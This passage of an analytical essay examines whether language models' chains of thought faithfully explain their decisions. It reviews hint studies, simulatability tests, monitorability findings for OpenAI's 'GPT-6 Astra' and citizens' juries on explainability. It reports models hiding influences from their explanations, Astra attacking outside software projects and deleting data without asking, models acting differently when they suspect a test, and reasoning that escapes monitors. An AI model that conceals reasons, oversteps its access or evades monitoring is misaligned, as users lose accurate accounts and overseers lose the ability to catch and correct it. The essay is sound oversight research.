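Perhaps a harmful hint clashes with the rest of the model's working, so the model has to address it in writing, while a helpful one only confirms what is already there. That would be a fairly innocent reason for not mentioning the helpful hint, but it is still a problem for our applicant. If postcodes really do help to predict who repays a loan, a model might use hers without mentioning it.

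Later tests have covered many more open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 of them on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Training method predicted this rate better than model size did. So the low figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 don't hold for reasoning models in general.

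The rates also depend on the method used to decide whether a model acknowledged the hint. Young reports that three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. For hints that appealed to an expert's opinion, some of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

Which part of a model's output a reader sees matters even more. Reasoning models produce a "thinking" text, which contains the chain of thought, and then a separate answer for the user. In the companion study *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched each part for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked", in 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

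| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the thinking text and the answer | 32.4% |
| In the thinking text only | 55.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged hints at the highest rate in the first study, but in 92.5% of its cases in this one, words connected with the hint appeared only in its thinking text. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave 819 such answers, and none contained a word connected with the hint.

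The percentages may not be exact. The search counted ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a model might use for other reasons. A model can also mention the professor while restating the question, without acknowledging that his opinion affected its answer. Some of the wrong answers may have been ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint.

Still, the gap between the thinking text and the answer is large. A bank's letter would be more like the answer, so our applicant would probably see the less informative text.

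### Predicting the answer to a changed question

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) expect hint tests to stop working because more capable models will no longer be misled by the hints. The 12 open-weight models still gave the hinted wrong answer in about 30% of the trials with a hint. Mayne and colleagues also object that such tests only expose failures and overlook the useful information in an explanation.

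Their own test is based on the idea that if a model says it diagnosed heart disease mainly because of the patient's age, a reader should be better able to guess its diagnosis for a younger patient with the same symptoms.

The model receives a description of one patient and gives a diagnosis and an explanation. The researchers pick a second patient who differs in one or two details. An observer who knows the first diagnosis predicts the model's diagnosis of the second patient, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. The model then diagnoses the second patient, and the researchers score both predictions.

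They measure the benefit as the *normalized simulatability gain*, or NSG:

> NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

Suppose observers predict 80% of the answers correctly without explanations and 86% with them. They gained 0.86 − 0.80 = 0.06 out of a possible 1 − 0.80 = 0.20, so the NSG is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 0.30. On balance, the explanations removed 30% of the observers' errors. An NSG of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative NSG would mean that the explanations made predictions worse.

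Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions were based on records about people and asked, for example, whether a patient had diabetes, an employee would soon leave, or someone earned over $50,000. In these pairs, the second question described another real record, which avoids the impossible patients that artificial changes can create. The observers were five language models.

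| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, and the first two rows show the lowest and highest gains. Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size, bigger models didn't reliably explain themselves better. For the Qwen models, the explanation in the answer was more useful than the chain of thought, which was more than five times as long. So an answer can leave out a hint and still be a better guide to a model's ordinary behaviour than the chain of thought.

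Even an unfaithful explanation might help the observer, just by reminding them of what usually matters in heart disease. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3.

Mayne and colleagues take these differences as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They may be right, since the model's own explanations did better in all five families. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when another model, with no access to the first one's workings, wrote the explanation. In Nisbett and Wilson's study, readers who hadn't seen a passage predicted its effect about as well as others reported it, and they seem to have relied on similar general knowledge.

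Without explanations, the observers often wrongly predicted that a small change in the question would change the answer. Explanations made this mistake much less common, which accounts for some of the gain. The two strongest observers made this mistake less often to begin with, and gained only about five percentage points in accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. The study included no human observers, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary citizen would gain.

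### A self-driving car and a principle

Explanations helped least on Moral Machines, a set of dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The average NSG there was 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes, and explanations from every Gemma 3 model made predictions worse.

In one dilemma, the car can continue ahead into a concrete barrier and kill the four people inside: two male doctors, a male executive and another man. Or it can swerve and kill two female doctors, a female executive and another woman, who are crossing on a red signal.

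GPT-5.2 chose the barrier. It wrote that four people would die either way, but that swerving would deliberately steer the car at pedestrians and endanger people who weren't in its path. It also wrote that safety and engineering ethics generally favour staying on course over swerving into an occupied crossing, and that pedestrians deserve strong protection even when they cross illegally.

The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that the women were in the car and the men were on the crossing. None of GPT-5.2's reasons depended on anyone's sex, since four people would still die either way and swerving would still mean steering at pedestrians. But this time GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also switched, although it had cited a principle of "not taking active measures" to cause direct harm.

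Both models chose the men's deaths both times. They may have been sparing the women and inventing a principle to justify it, but each model answered each version only once, and a model with no clear preference might choose differently if asked again. The researchers would have to ask both versions many times to find out.

Either way, the stated reason wasn't binding. The two cases differ only in the sex of the people who die, which neither model had given as a reason.

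In another example, closer to a loan application, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000 in 1994, and gave her executive job as the main reason. It didn't mention her race or marital status. For a black, divorced woman with the same job, education and hours, it predicted that she did not earn that much.

This may be discrimination, but two facts changed at once, so the pair doesn't show which one mattered. Across all the income questions, badly misleading explanations were more likely when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues therefore think the models were mostly bad at describing how they used relevant facts, rather than systematically concealing social bias.

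Among the ten models with reported figures, between about 6% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. Some of the observers might have been wrong without the explanation too. Even if explanations help on average, a person who receives a highly misleading one can't easily recognize it, because it reads much like the others.

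### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues argue that a language model computes along many paths at once, so a single line of written reasoning can capture at most one of them. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, agree that a readable account has to leave things out. But they argue that an account that doesn't mention a hint is shown only to be incomplete, and that the reasons it does give may still have helped produce the answer.

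They tested this by moving chains of thought between questions. Suppose a model normally answers A but switches to C when the question includes a professor's recommendation of C, and its new chain of thought doesn't mention the professor. The researchers remove the recommendation, insert that chain of thought, and measure the probability that the model answers C. If the chain of thought had no influence on the answer, inserting it would not change that probability.

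In fact it made C more likely for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The researchers also did the reverse, adding the professor to the question but keeping the original chain of thought. This often had a similar-sized effect, so the hint influenced answers partly through the chain of thought and partly independently of it. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, suggests why the chain of thought might not mention the hint. Models write things down partly because it helps them solve the problem, and writing down the hint wouldn't help much on a typical quiz question.

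This is good evidence against the view that models make up their chains of thought afterwards, but weaker evidence that those chains leave out nothing important. Suppose a manager tells a loan officer that an applicant looks risky. The officer reads the file with that in mind, writes down every weak point, and refuses the loan because of what she has written. Her notes led to the refusal and may all be true, but they don't mention the manager's remark, which the applicant would want to know about.

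Barez and colleagues would call the notes unfaithful, because in their view an explanation must disclose everything that made a difference, while Zaman and Srivastava would call the notes incomplete. This part of the dispute is about which word to use, and the choice hardly matters for accountability, because a court or ombudsman who sees only the notes doesn't know to ask about the manager.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models would often mention the hint if they had more room. They took 128 responses to each question and, using those that followed the hint, calculated the chance that at least one of several explanations would mention it. For Google's Gemma 3 4B and the professor's hint, the chance reached almost 90% with 16 explanations. With two subtler kinds of hint, the chance hardly rose for any of the small models.

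A model that mentioned the hint only 13% of the time would still have about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts. Our applicant receives one letter, so the rate for a single attempt matters more. Zaman and Srivastava accept that, for a single question, this measure can't establish whether the hint shaped every response or the model was only occasionally faithful. They rely on the difference between kinds of hint and on their other experiment to support the view that the hint shaped every response.

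The researchers also used a language model to judge whether each text mentioned the hint, but it did this poorly. Its judgments matched their own labels 80% of the time, but since most texts don't mention the hint, labeling every text "no mention" would also have matched fairly often. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it missed more than two-thirds of the real ones. The researchers therefore repeated part of their analysis on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

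The defence also covers only omissions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked pairs of questions that shouldn't get the same answer, such as whether town A is south of town B and whether B is south of A. Some models gave the same answer to both and supported it by applying different standards, without mentioning that the order of the two places had affected the answer.

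Barez and colleagues describe another kind of case, in which a model wrongly calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without mentioning the correction. The written step is false, as it was when Claude said it had carried the 1. More room to write wouldn't necessarily help, because the model has already written a step it didn't use.

Barez and colleagues are right that a chain of thought isn't enough to explain a model. This matters because they estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on the subject treated it as a way of interpreting one. Among papers on medical AI, 16 out of 42 did. But the stronger claim, that the written reasons have nothing to do with the answer, doesn't fit the experiment with the swapped texts. Explanations do improve observers' predictions on average, though even with explanations, observers were wrong about GPT-5.2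 nearly one time in five.

Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep using chains of thought for communication but check them by other means, such as changing a step to see whether the answer changes.

### Judging explanations by their use

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that existing tests of faithfulness suit language models. Such tests often change the input and compare the answers, but a model may give different answers to the same question, or change its answer because a comma is missing. It may also use general knowledge when researchers delete the words that its explanation relied on. If the answer then stays the same, the explanation might be false, or the model might have reached the same answer in another way.

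Mayne and colleagues avoid some of these problems. They used real records for most of their questions. They also questioned two models repeatedly to see how many of the errors inconsistency could explain, and found that it accounted for only a minority.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers also judge a self-explanation by whether it helps people make better decisions and act on them. For example, a medical model could give the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. She would assess its text as an argument and wouldn't need to believe that it described the model's reasoning.

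This seems sensible for a doctor who can examine the patient and order another test. Similarly, a mathematical proof can be valid whatever process led to it. An explanation could still mislead the doctor, though. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found explanations persuasive when the model's answer was wrong.

It works less well for someone affected by the model's decision. If the bank's letter gives our applicant's income as the reason when the real reason was her postcode, she might spend a year earning more only for the bank to refuse her again. Herrewijnen and colleagues say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and they want usefulness to complement faithfulness, not replace it.

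## GPT-6 Astra and reasoning that is not written down

Suppose a model decides to refuse our applicant before it writes anything about her. It then writes a page that weighs her income against her debts and concludes that the bank should turn her down. Every sentence on the page might be true, but the model would have refused her even if it hadn't written the page.

When a model has to write to reach its answer, the text contains at least part of the reasoning, and a person or a program can check it for signs of trouble. Developers have relied on such checks to supervise their models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, weakens this method because it can solve much harder problems than its predecessor without writing anything down.

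### Does the writing do any work?

With the triangle whose shorter sides measure 5 cm and 12 cm, a researcher could stop the chain of thought after "25 + 144 = 169" and make the model answer at once. If it still gives a perimeter of 30 cm, it didn't need to write the other steps. She could also insert an error by changing the third side from 13 to 16. If the model then answers 33, it used the altered number. If it answers 30, it either ignored that number or corrected it without saying so. Lanham and colleagues used both tests in 2023, and researchers still use versions of them.

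In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) also looked for the answer in a model's activations before it appeared in the text. They trained a *probe*, a small program that uses the activations up to some point in the chain of thought to predict which of four options the model will finally choose. At the same points, they made the model answer immediately. They also gave the text so far to a second language model and asked it to identify the answer the first had settled on, or to report that it couldn't tell. The researchers call the reasoning *performative* when the probe can predict the final answer but the second model can't identify it, because the text then reads as though the first model were still deciding.

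The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of questions. The easier set covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. The harder set has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that take several steps to answer. On the easier set, the probe was accurate almost from the beginning, while the reader caught up later. On the harder set, both started with accuracy close to chance and improved as the text went on.

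The researchers measured this by comparing how fast the probe and the reader improved. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 90% to 95% over a chain of thought while the reader's rises from 20% to 95%. Their gains differ by 70 percentage points, so the rate would be about 0.7. A rate near 0 means that they improve together, as they should if the model is working out its answer in the written text.

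| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The difference is large for R1 and smaller for GPT-OSS, so a hard question doesn't guarantee that a model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer. When the researchers stopped the models as soon as the probe was confident, they cut up to 80% of the text on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

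A probe shows only that the answer is already present in the activations, and the model might still change its answer. Boppana and colleagues found that when a model writes that it has made a mistake or suddenly realised something, the probe nearly always shows a large shift somewhere in the same response. So these statements are mostly genuine, although the shift doesn't reliably happen at the same point in the text.

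The researchers also compared models of different sizes from the R1 family. On the easier questions, the probe could generally detect the answer earlier in the larger models, probably because they store more knowledge and may recall an answer that a smaller model has to work out. This is bad for our applicant, because deciding on an ordinary loan is probably closer to the easier questions than to graduate physics, so a capable model may well have its answer before it starts to explain.

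### Having to write and tending to write

In July 2025 about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on reading models' reasoning for safety. The researchers argue that people can look for an intention to misbehave in a model's chain of thought, though they will miss some misbehaviour. They distinguish tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning from tasks where it only tends to write it out.

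The first kind exists because information in these models moves up through the layers and can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the text. A model with 100 layers can perform roughly 100 steps in a row, each building on the one before, before it writes its next token. That token then enters at the bottom, and another 100 steps can build on it. If a problem needs 1,000 such steps, the model has to use the text as its working memory.

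This argument doesn't show that the model has to write in readable English. It also doesn't cover anything the model can do in 100 steps. On those tasks, the model writes down its reasoning out of habit, and further training can change that habit without making the model less capable.

Korbak and colleagues therefore called monitorability fragile. According to TNW (2026), they asked developers to build standard tests for it, publish the results, and weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper and had to answer for Astra 14 months later.

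### What OpenAI reported about Astra

Before Astra, OpenAI had described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. In the model's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra does a task while a second model reads its chain of thought and answers a question about what it did, such as whether a planted hint affected the answer, which method Astra used, or whether it cheated. The score multiplies the share of real cases the second model catches by the share of innocent ones it clears. If it catches 80% and clears 90%, the score is 0.72. If it flags everything, the score is 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

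Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most chain-of-thought lengths, mainly because it writes less. Its chains of thought are shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. OpenAI found in 2025 that longer chains of thought are easier to monitor, and the gap mostly closes when Astra writes more.

The gap remained on some tasks. In health questions that tested the influence of a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason. Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so a patient who saw only the answer would be slightly better informed with Astra. By contrast, the open-weight models in Young's study had usually mentioned a hint in their thinking text but left it out of the answer.

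OpenAI also stopped the models from writing any reasoning, and found that Astra could still do many tasks that earlier models couldn't. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested this with competition mathematics. Without written working, Astra was right about half the time on problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol reached that rate only on problems that take a person 3.6 minutes. The institute had little time for its tests and warned that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. OpenAI has no current plans to let customers switch off the written reasoning.

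Astra is also much better than Sol at controlling the form of its chain of thought. When told to follow a rule such as using only lower-case letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI regards this as a bad sign, because a chain of thought that a model can shape at will is weaker evidence of what the model is doing.

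### Better behaved, by most tests

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless presents Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning that Astra more reliably does what people want and stays within its limits. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's records and had each model continue them in a simulation. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. OpenAI also tested whether each model would go beyond its authorised target when faced with a very hard or impossible task. It reports that Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did.

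The UK institute simulated difficult cybersecurity tests in which Astra appeared to have been given internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500 runs.

OpenAI thinks Astra's good results justify releasing it despite the loss of monitorability, but those results depend partly on monitorability. Some of the evidence of good behaviour comes from monitors that read the chain of thought, and Astra's chain of thought reveals less. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra also wrote that it might be in a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so it may have behaved better than it would outside a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that had three days with the model, found still higher rates of such remarks. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour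 in its tests weren't substantial evidence either way.

Still, a monitor can catch a visible act, such as deleting someone's data, without reading any reasoning. Monitors given only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol, although part of that gain came from flaws in the tests. The improvement is probably real for conspicuous misbehaviour, but much less certain for something like deliberately poor work, which looks the same from outside as an honest failure.

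### Recurrent depth

In the week of Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built part of the model in a new way. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, Kahn (2026) explains the method, called *recurrent depth* or a *looped transformer*. An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once, while a looped one passes it through the same block of layers several times before producing any text.

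If our 100-layer model ran a block of 20 layers five times instead of once, it could perform 180 steps in a row before writing the next token. Nobody could read what happened between the repeats, because the model passes lists of numbers from one repeat to the next. Looping is attractive because it can save computing power. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones while using 50% to 90% less.

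Kahn treats Astra's use of recurrent depth as fact and reports that several OpenAI researchers said the company had limited it to keep the reasoning legible. Davies and Bearman (2026) are more cautious, writing in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed that Astra uses recurrent depth.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, a model from 2023. If so, Astra doesn't do long stretches of thinking in hidden loops. OpenAI also says it is quite confident that changes in the model's design didn't cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. Outsiders have no published figures to check either statement against.

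In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) concedes that OpenAI can rely on chain-of-thought monitoring less and less, but gives other causes. Models now mix reasoning with using tools and talking to people, which developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better *pretraining*, the initial training on huge amounts of text, also makes them smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning.

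That last cause fits the finding that probes can read answers earlier in larger models. It also suggests that banning loops wouldn't be enough, because a model that knows more can do more in the same number of steps. If Pachocki's figure is right, the depth of OpenAI's models has changed only modestly since 2023, yet Astra's result on mathematics without written working was more than eight times Sol's.

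The critics reasonably reply that a small step can set a precedent. Several experts in Kahn's report worried less about Astra than about rivals who would copy the method and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and another co-author of the 2025 paper, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Greenblatt and colleagues have since proposed that developers report, with outside verification, the longest computation a model can perform without a readable intermediate step. Pachocki's factor of two is roughly that kind of number, but it has not been verified by outsiders.

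Other developers report some of the same difficulties. Davies and Bearman write that Google DeepMind found its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones, though it still considers the chain of thought legible and informative. After adjusting for length, Google DeepMind found no increase in the model's control over its reasoning. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class, and measured slightly more control in Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier version. But Anthropic's own audits suggest that unfaithful reasoning is becoming less common as its models improve.

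### Who gets to read the reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things an observer might see: the model's activations, the raw chain of thought, the developer's summary of it, and the explanation in the finished product. Each step away from the activations can lose or distort information. A summary may omit the points where the model expressed uncertainty or reversed a conclusion, making the reasoning look tidier than it was.

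Ordinary users generally see the last two, though even the summaries are not always available. When the UK institute used the same connection as OpenAI's customers, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

Developers read the raw chains of thought themselves and show them to a few outsiders on agreed terms. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, received them from several companies for a risk assessment in early 2026. Apollo Research could see Astra's raw chains of thought for two of its three days. It could not see Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with an older model.

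Pachocki says OpenAI has hidden the raw text of its models' reasoning from users since its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to make it look good. A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training their own models on it. Raw reasoning can also contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

The main reason for withholding the raw text is a good one, though frustrating for anyone who wants an explanation. Penalising a model for unwanted thoughts can teach it to conceal them instead of changing what it does. If customers complained about what they read and OpenAI trained the model to stop writing it, the text would become more plausible and less faithful, much as the model in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to convince its judges without becoming more accurate. So the public may have to do without the raw text for experts to keep learning from it.

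A lay citizen might not be able to understand even the reasoning that is written down. The UK institute found that Astra's reasoning is more compressed than that of earlier models. People can generally understand it, but it contains more unclear phrases. Davies and Bearman point to an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents that prints extracts from the agents' reasoning beside "plain-language interpretations", which most readers would have to trust.

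A reader who can see the reasoning may still misjudge it. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three language models to assess other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. On one model's analyses, it got 42% of its verdicts exactly right, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Across three models, it rejected only 4 of the 34 analyses that human reviewers had marked as wrong. One of those it accepted was based on a plain misunderstanding of how a standard function measures text. A human expert who saw the same material agreed with the original reviewers much more often than the jury did, so at least an expert could use the material to judge the analyses.

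### Five things developers could disclose

Davies and Bearman argue that monitoring a chain of thought works only if five conditions hold, and they propose a standard disclosure for each. They chose the disclosures from 21 candidates by scoring how informative and practical each was, and asked roughly ten researchers to review the best ones.

| What has to hold | What the developer would disclose |
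|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design, for qualified outsiders |
| People can read the text | An average legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) |
| The text is faithful | Results from several tests, since no single test detects every kind of unfaithfulness |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that it misses |
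| Reading the text adds something | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone |

The legibility score comes closest to what a lay citizen would want to know, because it measures whether a person who knows the language as well as the user does could follow the reasoning without help. A language model would assign the score, after researchers had calibrated the model against human ratings.

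Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three had fully reported the last item in the table and partly reported the other four, so the proposal looks achievable. But the companies use different tests, and the proposal lets them choose, because a fixed test would be easier to game and would keep them from adopting better ones. Readers therefore still couldn't easily compare Astra with Argon. Davies and Bearman want outside evaluators with deeper access to repeat the check, since most of the published results come from the companies' own tests.

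Disclosure also has a limited effect on what companies do. OpenAI published the fall in Astra's monitorability and drew much criticism, including questions from US senator Chris Van Hollen. It still released the model, and Davies and Bearman accept that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough. In Bovens's terms, the senator is a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, but he can't impose much of a consequence alone. OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring deteriorate beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are well aligned. The system card doesn't give the limit, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a future model had crossed it.

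## What citizens' juries wanted and what explanations did for lay users

The companies' disclosures about their models' reasoning would mostly go to experts. Lay citizens are more likely to encounter AI when a system makes a decision about them. In February 2019, 36 ordinary people in Manchester and Coventry spent five days considering how much an explanation of such a decision matters.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, commissioned two *citizens' juries* with a patient safety research centre. A citizens' jury is a group chosen to resemble the population, whose members hear evidence on a policy question, discuss it and reach a conclusion. The ICO was working with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, on guidance about explaining AI decisions. The jurors had to decide whether AI systems should give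 explanations even if that makes the systems' decisions less accurate.

### Four decisions and three systems

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe how the juries worked. From 451 applicants, the organisers picked 18 people for each jury, aiming to match the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also matched the jurors' views on automation to those in a national survey, and turned away anyone with special knowledge of the subject. Each juror received £500.

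On the first two days, one expert explained the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and another explained the law. A third argued for accuracy and a fourth for explanations. The jurors then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. For each use, they chose between three imaginary systems. System A was right 75% of the time and could show its reasoning from start to finish. System B was right 85% of the time and could show which facts mattered, but not how. System C was right 95% of the time and gave no explanation.

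| Decision | A: full explanation, 75% accurate | B: partial explanation, 85% accurate | C: no explanation, 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job shortlisting | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Rehabilitation of offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical votes, system A would misdiagnose 25 of 100 patients and system C would misdiagnose 5, and hardly any jurors thought an explanation was worth 20 more mistakes. The other votes were closer, but even in the vote on offenders, where explanations had the most support, 21 of the 36 jurors gave up at least part of the explanation for a more accurate system. On job shortlisting, the Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose B.

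### Why medicine came out differently

For stroke diagnosis, the jurors cared most about a fast, correct result, and some pointed out that patients don't usually ask how a doctor reached a diagnosis. For kidney transplants, one group compared a match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) also reports that jurors thought an explanation would be of limited use to patients because they couldn't change the medical facts behind the decision.

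Jurors wanted a rejected job applicant to learn how to improve, to be able to challenge a wrong reason, and to see that the system wasn't biased. They also thought accuracy meant less in recruitment, since there may be no single best person for a job. In the police case, some doubted that AI could judge at all whether a person would reoffend. They worried about the long-term effects of a mistake, and thought an explanation would give the officer and the offender something to discuss.

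The jurors mostly valued an explanation for what a person could do with it. By that reasoning, a refused loan is closer to a rejected job application than to a stroke, because the applicant may be able to raise her income or contest the decision. Most jurors also cared less about explanations in settings where people don't normally give them, and none thought AI should explain itself in every setting.

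Accountability came up only in the medical cases, where the jurors had been most willing to give up explanations. The jurors asked who would be responsible if system C made a fatal mistake. One juror thought an explanation mattered only once something had gone wrong and an inquiry had begun, but an inquiry into system C would have no explanation to examine.

The votes depend heavily on how the organisers set up the choice. The ICO acknowledges that the trade-off between accuracy and explanation may be false, since there are ways to explain very accurate systems. Some participants at its meetings with industry said that companies use technical difficulty as an excuse when the real obstacle is cost. The questions may also have led jurors to think like the majority, who get a correct decision. Some industry participants doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so easily if they had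 imagined being misdiagnosed.

The jurors also knew that system C was 95% accurate because the organisers had told them, whereas a real patient would have to trust somebody's test. Van der Veer and colleagues mention another problem, the choice of witnesses. In the medical cases, the witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other cases, jurors heard from people who would use the system, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender.

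A survey study, *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, reports much the same preference as the juries. But its researchers also told participants that a more accurate AI is often harder to explain, so it shares the juries' main weakness.

Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, held three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US, using examples that included credit scoring. Participants saw AI as good at mechanical tasks but largely incapable of morally complex judgement. They also wanted *negotiability*, the paper's term for the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work around the system. For example, a credit applicant whose income dipped while she cared for a sick parent may want someone to take that into account more than she wants to know how the model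 weighed it.

The juries met almost four years before ChatGPT came out, so people who now use chatbots every day might vote differently. The jurors were unusually well prepared. *Citizens Juries on Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Jefferson Center, the US organisation that helped run the juries, quotes one juror who came away feeling "like quite an expert". Someone who gets an explanation with a decision will usually have only a few minutes to consider it, without help from expert witnesses.

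### More agreement with right and wrong answers

One juror worried that doctors would follow a machine that was nearly always right even when it was wrong, especially if it gave no explanation. Researchers call following a system's wrong advice *overreliance*. In experiments with lay people, explanations have often increased overreliance, although one might expect them to reduce it by helping readers notice bad reasoning and reject the answer.

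In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An imaginary AI called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
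|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave no sources, an explanation made people more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and more confident in their final answers. The high rates of agreement with wrong answers partly reflect the choice of questions. In a pilot, fewer than half of people had answered each question correctly on their own, so Theta's wrong answers were often what people would have guessed anyway.

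The researchers asked people how well each response justified its answer, but didn't test whether people understood the explanations. On a seven-point scale, explanations scored 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. The researchers produced the explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct.

Whether explanations do harm depends on how often the system is right. If Theta were right nine times in ten and people reacted in the same way, explanations would raise the share of correct final answers from about 63% to 72%, because people would accept more of Theta's good advice, though they would also catch fewer of its mistakes. A company could reasonably call this an improvement, but it would be worse for the people whose cases the system got wrong, whom the juries' questions made it easy to overlook.

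### A feeling of understanding

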